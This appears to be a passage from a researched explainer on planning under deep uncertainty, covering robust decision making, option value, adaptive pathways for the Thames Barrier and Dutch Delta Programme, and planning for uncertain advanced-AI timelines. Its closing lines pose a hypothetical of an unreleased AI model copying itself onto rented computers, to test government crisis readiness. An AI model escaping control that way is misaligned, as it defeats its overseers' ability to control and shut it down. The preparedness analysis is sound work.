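In practice, the choice of method may matter less than this example implies. Hall and colleagues (2012) and Matrosov and colleagues (2013) compared info-gap theory with RDM and found that the two gave similar, though not identical, results. Those comparisons don't resolve Sniedovich's objection for cases where the best guess is far from the truth. RDM avoids this weakness by testing plans across the whole range of futures, but its results depend on how the analysts choose that range.

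### Does counting futures amount to assigning probabilities?

An analyst can report that a plan succeeds in 90% of the futures tested without claiming that it has a 90% chance of success. But if she prefers it to a plan that succeeds in 60% of them, she seems to be treating all the futures as equally likely. Her choice is mathematically the same as giving every future an equal probability, scoring success as 1 and failure as 0, and choosing the plan with the highest expected score. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this in 1972, in an early paper on robustness.

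The count also depends on how analysts divide up the possibilities. Suppose the town will accept any option that costs at most £35 million more than the best one for that future. In the original table, no wall and the medium wall are each acceptable in two futures out of three, and the high wall is acceptable only in high water. If the engineers split high water into three futures, caused by storms, heavy rain and melting snow, with the same costs in each, the high wall becomes acceptable in three futures out of five, while the others are still acceptable in two. The high wall is now the most robust option, although nothing about the river has changed. The town could object that the three new futures should share the weight of the old one, but those weights would look very much like probabilities.

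The same problem arose when the Bureau of Reclamation chose 400 flow sequences for the Colorado River, a process described in its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026). The agency took 36 from recent records, 64 from climate models, and 100 from a statistical method that combines a drying trend with greater variability. It created another 50 by rearranging the years of a 16th-century drought. The last 150 came from a collection of 5,600 that combined older climate projections with ancient patterns of wet and dry years. The agency first removed 996 very wet sequences from this collection because it doubted their high flows and did not want them to make the final set wetter.

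The agency chose the final 400 sequences with an algorithm that picks sequences as different as possible from those already in the set, to leave few gaps. It did not intend the mixture to show how likely each flow was. In at least half of the sequences, the driest decade is drier than any in the historical record. Using this mixture may have been sensible, but it was a judgment about which futures should count. A different mixture would have changed each plan's score and might have changed the ranking, since some plans cope better with drought and others with floods.

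The finding about a ten-year drought depends less on the mixture, because it describes a condition for failure rather than how often that condition will occur. It still depends on the mixture somewhat, because the agency set the 11.9 million threshold so that about 90% of the futures predicted to succeed did so, and that percentage was calculated from the same set of futures.

### Mogensen and Thorstad's answer

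Mogensen and Thorstad consider whether planners could avoid the problem by counting probability distributions instead of futures. They begin with the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy to settle on best-guess probabilities and maximise expected value. RDM's supporters object that the plan that looks best under those probabilities may be disastrous under others the evidence allows.

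But almost any plan will look bad under some distribution. The objection has force only if a planner can show that more of the plausible distributions count against the plan than for it. There may be infinitely many distributions, so the planner needs a way to measure the size of each group. That measure looks like a second layer of probabilities, describing how likely each distribution is to be correct.

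Savage had already argued that a second layer leads back to a single set of probabilities. If a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the right probability of high water is 10%, and a 50% chance that it is 40%, her overall probability is

(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 25%.

She could use that figure to calculate an expected cost in the ordinary way. It is also hard to see how evidence too poor to support one precise distribution could support precise probabilities for all the candidates.

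Mogensen and Thorstad's possible answer is that no single distribution in the set is the correct one. On a view that the philosopher James Joyce defends, incomplete evidence calls for incomplete opinions, and the whole set is the right response to it. The weight a planner gives to part of the set therefore cannot be the chance that the true distribution lies there, and is more like the number of votes a group has on a committee.

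Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that this answer works. People may find the weights appealing only because they are in effect treating them as probabilities. RDM's supporters often write that the probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The answer also doesn't apply to most RDM studies, because they count futures, and exactly one future will come true. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection is harder to escape in those studies.

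This objection is strongest against planners who choose a plan because of its score. It applies less to those who use the runs to find out how a plan could fail, since a single failure can reveal a weakness no matter how many other futures the plan survives. Helgeson argues that these methods mainly help people set up a decision, including which options and possibilities to consider, and are less useful for choosing between the options.

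### Satisficing and approval voting

If planners may count probability distributions, they must still decide whether to count those under which an option is best or those under which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two methods to voting systems, with each distribution as a voter.

In the 1960s, Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability distributions. If every way of dividing 100% between low, middle and high water gets equal weight, building no wall has the lowest expected cost in 12.5% of cases, the medium wall in 62.5% and the high wall in 25%, so the medium wall is the choice.

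Now suppose the town considers three almost identical medium walls, in brick, concrete and steel, and they split the medium wall's votes equally. Each gets about 21%, and the high wall wins with 25%. Mogensen and Thorstad highlight this kind of vote-splitting because officials can divide almost any policy into many versions. The town's choice between a medium and a high wall should not depend on how many versions are on the list.

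Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, but with distributions in place of voters. Suppose an option is acceptable under a distribution if its expected cost is at most £75 million. Building no wall is then acceptable under 44% of the distributions, the medium wall under 81% and the high wall under 100%. Adding more versions of the medium wall doesn't change these figures, because the £75 million limit is fixed. If options were instead judged by how close they came to the best one available, a new option could change the result, as the barrage did.

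This argument has limits. With a standard of £60 million, the approval rates are 30%, 61% and 0%, so the medium wall wins instead. The percentages also depend on giving every distribution equal weight, which Mogensen and Thorstad were unsure could be justified. They add that approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite but worse than some other system without a standard of acceptability.

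Another worry about satisficing is that it seems to let people choose an option that is worse than another in every future, as long as it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using "good enough" only as a first test. Planners could then reject any option that another beats in every future, and use other reasons to choose among the rest.

### How likely must a bad future be?

RDM analysts often bring probabilities back at the end, once they know which ones matter. In the town's case, the medium wall's expected cost is £30 million plus £80 million times the chance of high water. This equals the high wall's £70 million when

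30 + 80h = 70, so h = 50%.

Hydrologists who put the chance of high water at 10% and 40% can therefore agree that the high wall is too expensive, if they care only about average cost. They may still disagree about the medium wall. If middle water has a 20% chance, having no wall is cheaper on average only when the chance of high water is below 15%, so they need to settle only whether it is above or below that break-even point.

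Robalino and Lempert similarly ended their study with a map. One axis showed the probability of severe climate damage, and the other showed the probability of large obstacles to the spread of new technology. Taxes with subsidies had the higher expected output when both probabilities were moderate or large. Readers could find their own beliefs on the map without first having to agree on the probabilities.

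Lempert and colleagues describe a case in which this approach challenged official estimates. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, Congress was considering whether to renew the programme and wanted to know if it would save taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain inputs thousands of times. The two inputs that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for.

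The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that the programme would save money under almost any other assumption about compensation, and across a wide range of estimates for the chance of a large attack. Decision-makers therefore had to judge whether Congress would really leave the owners of destroyed buildings without help, but they didn't need to predict an attack precisely.

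Helgeson explains how starting from a standard can also reduce forecasters' work. In a simplified study of Boston's water supply, Brown and colleagues (2012) set a standard of meeting all demand in 95% of years. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the existing reservoirs to miss it. Climate scientists would need to estimate only the chance that the future climate would be too dry, instead of a probability for every combination. This loses detail, because "too dry" includes both climates in which the system just misses the standard and climates in which it runs short every other year. The line between acceptable and too-dry climates also applies only to the existing reservoirs, and a new reservoir would need its own.

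### Do the methods lead to better decisions?

RAND's researchers report that their methods have influenced decisions. The California water agency adopted a revised plan and won support for it even from people who doubted climate change. Congress renewed the terrorism insurance programme. For the Colorado River, the Bureau of Reclamation published an online tool for designing and testing reservoir rules. By November 2025, its 791 registered users had created 356 strategies. The bureau used some of this work to draw up its official alternatives.

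These examples show that officials find the methods useful, but not that the methods improve their decisions. The accounts come from the organisations that carried out or commissioned the work. The fall from 120 failures to 25 in California is a result from RAND's model, not a measure of how much money the agency has saved. Congress might have renewed the insurance programme without RAND's analysis, and nobody knows what the agency or Congress would have done with a different method.

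In 2006, Lempert and his co-authors wrote that researchers must ultimately test empirically whether RDM improves decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing evaluations cover how people use and perceive the tools, because the long-term results are not yet available. Researchers have evidence that traditional forecasting methods fail under deep uncertainty, but this doesn't show that RDM works better than the other alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that, for now, the case for robust satisficing over long periods has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable.

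Better evidence might come from decisions with quicker results. Researchers could compare similar water agencies that do and don't use RDM, and record their costs and shortages through several droughts. They would have to allow for the possibility that agencies willing to try a new method were already better run.

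## When should a plan commit, wait or change course?

A town that can choose its flood wall only once has to prepare for every plausible future at the start. If it can build in stages, it can find out how fast the water is rising before it spends most of the money. But a flood may come while it waits, so the town needs to know how much it gains by waiting and how long it can delay each step.

### The value of keeping a choice open

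Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing and preserving land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. A society that preserves a wilderness can still build there later if few people turn out to value it, but one that builds first can't get the wilderness back. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which planners miss if they ignore what they could learn later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

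Economists call this extra value "option value" or "quasi-option value". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of what people learn by putting off an irreversible step. It exists only if the results of the step are uncertain and more information will arrive. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about average results should count it too.

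Suppose a coastal town could build a flood defence now for £100 million. Or it could pay £10 million to keep the site free of houses, and in ten years it will know whether it needs the defence. The chance that it will is 40%. If the town waits, its expected cost in millions of pounds is

10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50.

That is half the cost of building now, but it leaves out any flood damage during the ten years. Waiting is cheaper only if the expected damage in that time, D, is below £50 million. The town doesn't need an exact probability to decide. If D is zero, waiting is cheaper unless the chance of needing the defence is above 90%. If D is £30 million, that threshold falls to 60%.

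The advantage of waiting comes from what the town learns. Suppose the town would lose £400 million if it needed the defence and didn't have it. If it waited ten years and learned nothing, its expected loss without the defence would still be £160 million, so it would build and pay £110 million in total. Learning whether it needs the defence reduces that expected cost to £50 million, so the information is worth £60 million. After paying for the land, the town is on average £50 million better off than if it had built at once.

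If a flood is instead the first sign that the town needs the defence, and that one flood does all the damage, waiting costs £10 million for the land plus a 40% chance of losing £400 million. That averages £170 million, compared with £100 million for building now. The information arrives too late to use, so the town gains nothing by waiting and wastes the money it spent on the land. This matters most when losses are permanent. If more floods would follow, the town could still build on the site after the first one, and waiting would be cheaper on average if that first flood cost less than £125 million.

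Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original result assumes information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Sometimes people learn only by acting. If engineers can't tell how a soft riverbank will bear a wall until they build a short stretch of it, they learn nothing by waiting, and building that stretch first is more useful.

Irreversibility can be a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait. The town can't get its money back if the wall proves unnecessary, but it also can't undo a flood that the wall would have prevented. Reserving the site is attractive because it costs little and saves the town from having to buy and demolish houses there if it later decides to build.

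### From tipping points to pathways

Planners often have a dozen possible measures and no agreed probabilities, so they can't calculate option value this neatly. A method called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways helps them put the measures in order and decide when to move from one to the next. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016) describes its steps.

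The planners first agree on what counts as success, such as a flood no more than once in a thousand years. They then work out the conditions under which the present defences would stop meeting that standard, which they call an adaptation tipping point. Suppose the town's existing wall meets the standard until the sea has risen by 50 cm. The planners can establish this without predicting sea level. They need scenarios only to estimate when the tipping point will be reached, which is in 100 years if the sea rises by 5 mm a year and in 50 years if it rises by 10 mm a year.

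Next, they do the same for every measure that could follow, and map the possible routes from one measure to another. Kwakkel and colleagues give an invented example in which the present policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Planners can then choose among four actions. A and D work for the next hundred years in every scenario, and C does in all but one. B lasts only about five years, after which the planners must switch to one of the others. If B is cheap, it may be a good way to gain five years of information, but only if it doesn't block the routes to A, C and D. Planners can check this on the map before they spend any money.

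Finally, the planners choose a few preferred routes. They decide what to do immediately, which signs to monitor, and which reading of each sign, called the trigger, will start the next measure. Some AI companies also use triggers in their safety policies.

The method complements Robust Decision Making, which is good at finding the conditions in which a plan fails but offers less guidance on changing the plan over time. On the Colorado River, for example, a ten-year average flow below 11.9 million acre-feet could serve as a tipping point. Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge that both methods work best when people largely agree on the goals and which system they are studying. A pathways map can show how people's values affect which route they choose, but it can't determine which values should take priority.

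### How early a trigger must come

Every measure has a lead time, the time from the decision to start it until it works. The trigger must come at least that long before the tipping point:

time of trigger + lead time ≤ time of tipping point.

Suppose the town's next measure is a barrier that takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, it will rise by 15 cm in that time, so the town can wait until the rise reaches 35 cm. If the sea rises by 10 mm a year, the town must start at 20 cm. When the town doesn't know which rate to expect, 20 cm is the safe trigger, but if the sea rises at the slower rate, the town will finish the barrier 30 years before it needs it.

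Preparation lets the town wait longer before it starts building. If it buys the land and completes the designs in advance, it cuts the lead time to 10 years and can safely set the trigger at 40 cm. If the rise is slow, the barrier will then be only 10 years early.

Planners can easily underestimate lead times by counting only construction. London's Thames Barrier opened 31 years after the North Sea flood of 1953 that led to it. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, reports that officials chose the site in the late 1960s and work began in 1974, so construction took only the last ten of those years. Monitoring can add to the delay, because officials who check the sea level every five years may notice a trigger almost five years late.

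Even with an adaptive plan, the town needs a forecast when the lead time is long, but the forecast only has to cover the lead time rather than the whole century. The 20 cm trigger is safe only if the sea rises by no more than 10 mm a year for the following 30 years.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier works with walls along the river. The Environment Agency, the public body that runs it, closes the gates when it expects a tide to spill over the walls upstream. Each closure leaves less time for maintenance, so the agency wants to average no more than 50 a year. As the sea rises, more high tides will force a closure unless someone raises the upstream walls. Eventually the barrier itself will be too low to hold back the worst storm tides.

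The Environment Agency published its first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. It checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, barrier closures and the condition of the walls, and updates the plan every ten years. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that these reviews change only the date by which the walls must reach the height required at each stage, not the height itself. Sea level in the estuary rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018.

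The first full review brought several dates forward, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out.

| Step | 2012 plan | Updated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
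| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The upstream date moved because the agency expected to reach its limit on closures sooner. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates many possible combinations of sea level, tides, storms and river flow. The model accounts for natural tidal cycles, which make closures more frequent in some years than in others, and uses newer climate data.

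The date for deciding on the barrier moved for a different reason. The agency still expected to need the new arrangement in 2070, but it now allowed 30 years instead of 20 to plan, approve and build it. It also raised the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Much of the review's correction was therefore to lead times, which the agency had set too short.

The review also reopened the choice between options. In 2012 the agency had favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further downstream. It later found that the options were much closer in costs and benefits, and kept all of them open. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options and explains that the agency needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses. For a new barrier, it has identified search areas of 4 km² at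 Long Reach and 7 km² at Gravesend Reach. Keeping these options open involves the same kind of cost as the town's £10 million, but on a much larger scale and in a place where demand for land is very high.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than they had expected. According to The Greenwich Wire's account, a new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build. If it took the full 30 years, a decision in 2040 would leave just enough time to finish by 2070. To have a new barrier by 2060, the government would need to decide by 2030, and to have one by 2050 it would have needed to decide by 2020.

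The same report put closures at 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The Environment Agency's one way to reduce the number sooner is to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which it plans to do from 2035, according to its *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)*.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands uses adaptive pathways for the whole country. Its Delta Programme covers flood defence, fresh water and the effects of extreme weather on towns and farmland. Officials review its main decisions every six years, and published the results of their first review in the programme for 2021. The Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented the second review on 7 September 2026.

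*Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, reports that the reviewers sorted earlier choices into those that still hold, those that could work better, and those that need changing or need an alternative that officials should start preparing. Verdaas concluded that the country could not continue as before. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that he wanted to raise yearly spending on water from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion, to at least 2%. He also wanted new pumps at IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, to move river water out to sea as the sea level rises.

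Verdaas said that preparations to replace the Maeslant storm surge barrier, near Rotterdam, should start now. Officials expect to replace it between 2070 and 2100, mainly because of its age rather than sea-level rise. Starting in 2026 leaves at least 44 years, which is more than the longest estimate of how long a new Thames barrier would take.

The Dutch face the same trade-off between gates and walls as London. According to an outline of the 2026 Deltaprogramma, operators could close the Maeslant barrier less often if they closed it only at higher water levels, but engineers would then have to strengthen the dikes behind it, and councils would have to keep land free for that work. People building outside the dikes would have to build higher. The choice of when to close the barrier therefore determines which land the country must reserve decades in advance.

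Verdaas did not expect engineering to prevent all the damage. In areas where salt water is reaching the soil, farmers may have to change their crops. Pathways maps usually keep the goal fixed and change the measures, but the review also questioned whether the country could keep using all its land as it does now.

### How adaptive plans fail

**The signal may be noisy or late.** Thames Barrier closures can increase because of heavy rain as well as a rising sea. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* counts 4 closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and more than 100 between 2000 and early 2014. Of the 43 closures in the 2013–14 season up to 18 February, 38 were for river floods after heavy rain and only 5 were for high tides. The season's total reached 50, so a trigger of 50 closures in any one year would have set off a costly response mainly because of a wet winter.

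The agency avoids this mistake by using a long-run average, but averages react slowly. If closures rise by one a year, a ten-year average is always 4.5 below the latest figure, so it reaches 50 closures four and a half years late. The agency therefore uses projections as well as counts.

Errors in the signal also reduce the value of waiting. Suppose the coastal town's ten-year study misses a quarter of the cases in which it needs a defence, and gives a false alarm in a fifth of the others. The expected cost of waiting is then

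10 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 400) + 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 92.

Waiting is still better than building now, but by £8 million instead of £50 million. A modest amount of flooding in the meantime would make building now the better choice.

**People come to depend on a plan's first step.** Engineers designed the Thames Barrier to keep out the sea. Over several decades, its operators also began closing it to protect against river floods further upstream, as the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page* explains. The extra closures threaten its reliability as a sea defence, but people in west London now depend on them, so the agency has to arrange other protection with those communities before it can stop. Reserving land for a future barrier could cause a similar problem if the people who use the land in the meantime resist giving it up.

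**Decision-makers may ignore the trigger.** Agreeing on a trigger doesn't pay for the work or oblige a later government to do it. The province of Zuid-Holland has said that the Dutch fund for large water projects will need about €40 billion by 2050 but has only €28 billion (Omroep Archipel, *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*). On the Thames, ownership is part of the difficulty. ICE, the British civil engineers' professional body, says more than 3,000 riverside owners are responsible for flood defences, many of which will need raising or replacing. Engineers and officials have discussed whether this will require a new law.

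Even a legal standard may not ensure that the work happens on time. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* reports that two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers failed to meet their legal requirements in 2025, after a maintenance backlog. The operator says it has since made many technical improvements and monitors the barriers more closely.

**Officials can present delay as flexibility.** Three Dutch provinces recently replaced a single 2030 deadline for improving regional dikes with separate dates for each area. In Blik op Nieuws' *Aanpak voor veilige waterkeringen in een veranderend klimaat*, they say they have not lowered their safety requirements and will monitor progress strictly. Different dates make sense if some dikes are in better condition than others. But the provinces also cite shortages and practical difficulties. Those problems explain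 why the work is late, but they don't show that it can safely wait. Outsiders can judge such a change only if officials publish the condition each new date depends on and how much lead time remains.

### Do governments keep to their adaptive plans?

No one seems to have systematically counted how often governments have acted when an agreed trigger was reached. The best-known plans are recent, and most of their expensive steps are still decades away.

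The closest figures are for scheduled measures rather than ones set off by a trigger. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) examined the first phase of the Delta Programme's freshwater plan, which ran from 2015 to 2021. Nearly three quarters of the measures were late, and the 15 that concerned the main rivers and lakes were late by an average of three years. The first phase cost €513 million, 40% more than the planned €365 million. The minister had regarded these measures as easy, and many were already planned before the programme adopted them, so harder steps may well do worse. Monitoring can also be late. A system for continuously measuring the flow of a branch of the Rhine was four years behind.

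The auditors found that measures often stayed on schedule when the minister helped to pay for them and involved regional authorities early. They didn't test this in an experiment, and ministers may be more willing to fund projects that are already going well. Still, the finding suggests that planners should agree on who will pay at the same time as they agree on the trigger.

The Environment Agency has kept reviewing the Thames plan, though not quite on time. It published the updated plan, intended for 2022, in April 2023. The next check of the indicators was due in 2025, and the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) records that a summary appeared in August 2026. In the ten-year review, the agency moved its deadlines when the evidence changed, as an adaptive plan requires. Changing a deadline is easy, however, and the agency and the riverside owners have yet to raise most of the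 walls.

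## How should people and governments plan for advanced AI when forecasts keep moving?

In a June 2025 critique of *AI 2027*'s forecasting model, the physicist titotal objected to people basing life decisions on the model. Titotal advised them to look for plans that could cope with extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that "could blow up in your face" if their expectations were badly wrong. The critique started an argument about what to do when even the best available forecast is poor.

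### Acting on a weak forecast

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal drew six curves of AI progress that could each plausibly be fitted to METR's data on the length of task AI can complete. On five of them, superhuman coders arrive somewhere between mid-2026 and 2035. On the sixth, progress levels off and they never arrive. Two of the curves fitted the eleven data points almost equally well, but by 2030 AI could complete tasks of any length on one and tasks of only a few months on the other. If the data fit such different curves about equally well, a forecaster who picks one is relying mostly on judgment, and elaborate modelling can hide this from readers. Someone who gives up a degree because of the model may be taking a much bigger risk than they realise.

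Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that their forecast was still the least bad one available and challenged others to do better. Their revised model had median dates of 2029 and 2030, but still gave superhuman coders a roughly 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the original model had understated its uncertainty. But he argued that people can't put off their decisions until someone builds a better model, and that without this one many would simply guess. One of his readers pointed out that a forecast of 2027 made in 2025 could be too early by decades but too late by at most two years, so allowing for more uncertainty mostly means adding later dates.

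In another reply, someone who works on AI governance argued that inaction is also a bet, as it was for the grower who left her seedlings uncovered. People who had acted on forecasts that AI would come soon had mostly changed careers, saved more, donated sooner, or put off having children, starting a doctorate or buying a house. The person replying thought these were reasonable precautions that would do no lasting damage if AI came late. Most people were doing nothing, which is hard to call robust if there is a fair chance of transformative AI in their lifetimes.

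Many of these choices pass titotal's own test, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The exceptions are choices that people can't reverse, which need much better evidence than the others. People can spend extra savings later, but they may lose the chance to have children if they wait three years, and they can't get donations back.

### When plans for early and late arrival don't mix

A harder objection to robust planning, from the same reply, is that there may be no good government policy plan that suits every possible arrival date for transformative AI. Politicians may accept very different measures in the next two to five years than over the next few decades. An adviser who expects it soon might try to work with the current administration, while one who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. An adviser who does some of each may do badly in either case.

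Suppose a government has two plans, with these benefits:

| Plan | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| For early arrival | 10 | 3 |
| For late arrival | 1 | 8 |

If p is the chance of early arrival, the plans are equally good when

10p + 3(1 − p) = p + 8(1 − p), so p = 5/14, or about 36%.

If the forecast rises from 28% to 50%, the plan should therefore change. A rise from 60% to 90% is larger but shouldn't change the plan, because the plan for early arrival is better at both figures.

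If the government splits its budget equally and each plan delivers half its benefits, the total is 5.5 whether AI comes early or late. No other split guarantees as much. Spending everything on the plan for early arrival guarantees only 3, and spending everything on the plan for late arrival guarantees only 1. But no mixture has a higher average than the better of the two plans. At a 50% chance of early arrival, for example, the plan for early arrival averages 6.5, compared with 5.5 for the equal split.

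Mixtures do better if returns diminish, meaning that each extra pound spent on a plan achieves less than the one before. Suppose quadrupling the money spent on a plan only doubles its benefits. If the government spends a share x of its budget on the plan for early arrival, the expected benefit is

(3 + 7p)√x + (8 − 7p)√(1 − x).

The best split now changes gradually with the forecast.

| Chance of early arrival | Best plan with constant returns | Best share for the early plan with diminishing returns |
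|---|---|---|
| 28% | Late | 40% |
| 36% | Either | 50% |
| 50% | Early | 68% |
| 60% | Early | 78% |
| 90% | Early | 97% |

Splitting the budget also means that reacting slowly to new forecasts does less harm. Suppose the chance of early arrival rises from 28% to 50% and the government doesn't adjust. With diminishing returns, where it has split the budget, it loses about 4% of the benefit it could have had, but with constant returns it is still following the plan for late arrival and loses 31%.

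The person who replied doubted that returns to work on AI governance had diminished much, because so few people were planning for advanced AI to arrive either early or late. Returns also diminish less for one person than for a large group. A ministry can assign staff to both plans, but an adviser who spends half a career on each may never become good enough at either.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

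In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should use a wide range of dates for the arrival of transformative AI instead of asking whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed experts disagree, and most are very unsure of their own forecasts. Ord's median is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Even Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, gave a wide range. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the probability.

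Ord warns officials not to pick whichever credible date for advanced AI suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't carry on as if it won't. Officials also can't wait until the date is clear, because by then they will have time only for crude measures.

He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk pay too little attention to late arrival. By 2035, different companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want. A plan built around today's politicians would then be out of date. People who had loudly predicted an earlier date might also have lost credibility. *Decision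 Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) similarly warns that relying on predictions in policy advice can undermine trust when experts are sure to be surprised.

Ord also defends work that takes years to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only 20%. More generally, suppose a slow project would be worth V if it finished in time and nothing if AI came first, which has probability p. It is better than a quick project worth v if

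V > v/(1 − p).

The slow project has to be worth 1.25 times as much as the quick one if p = 20%, twice as much if p = 50%, and five times as much if p = 80%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI. Quick work also has the advantage that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each can make more difference. He therefore wants the community to pursue both quick and slow projects, with different people doing the work that suits them.

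He was writing before the revisions of November 2026. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks would arrive by January 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that similar AI would arrive before 2028, a year sooner. Nearly all of that range is above the 36% break-even point in the two-plan example. Slow projects also have to be much more valuable to be worth starting. A book started now might not have much impact until the end of 2031, and someone who accepts the new forecasts could easily put the chance of AI arriving before then at 80%.

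The revisions are a good reason to shift effort towards preparing for early arrival, but not to drop plans for late arrival. They come from one group, rely heavily on METR's study of one company and assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments did slow it, work meant for late arrival would become more useful. The two-plan calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the government can't change the chance of early arrival.

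### Policies that don't depend on the date

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that people spend far too much time on timelines. They argue that the risk has been high enough to justify a pause for years, so moving a forecast by 18 months changes nothing. They also think a strategy that changes with every new AI model is too fragile. They have seen people abandon good projects whose impact would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. These people forget that a project can do some good before it peaks, and that AI may arrive after the median forecast date.

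Critics of this view agree that people fixate on median dates. But they think better forecasts are still useful, partly because many influential people, including some in government, don't expect dramatic changes from AI soon. Careful forecasts have persuaded some of them to pay attention. Lifland and colleagues, for example, use their own forecast to argue that an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, is urgent because AI may be able to take over AI research in 2027 and companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

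The case for a policy doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives only if the policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for every arrival date that people take seriously. Requiring companies to report serious accidents probably passes this test, since reporting takes little effort and is useful whenever powerful AI arrives. An indefinite pause is harder to justify this way. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 would probably prefer to start the pause later, because starting today would mean losing decades of medical and economic progress, while someone who thinks AI is already close to causing a catastrophe would accept those losses.

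### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may commit to measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the damage may come first. Waiting has option value only if the evidence arrives in time to use it, and fast progress in AI leaves less time.

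The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience, meaning measures that help society notice and absorb harm, such as incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They regard AI as a normal technology that will change society gradually, and worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if this view is right. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for instance, might prevent some misuse but would also concentrate power and create single points of failure.

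Resilience is also useful to people who expect much faster change. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies plan mainly to prevent accidents and say too little about what everyone should do when prevention fails. Even very reliable safeguards will fail sometimes. If they stop 99% of dangerous incidents, and there are 100 independent incidents, the chance that at least one gets through is

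1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Mengesha still thinks prevention matters most for existential risks, because resilience can't help if nobody is able to recover. Companies have little incentive to invest in resilience, since they would bear the cost while the benefits spread across society. Public authorities may therefore have to fund it or require it.

### Which capabilities should a government prepare?

UK officials put an influenza pandemic at the top of their risk register from 2008 to 2020. They did not plan for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, which was a defining feature of COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue against preparing mainly for the most likely threats. The UK's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, which could leave out much of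 what advanced AI might do.

One proposal is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

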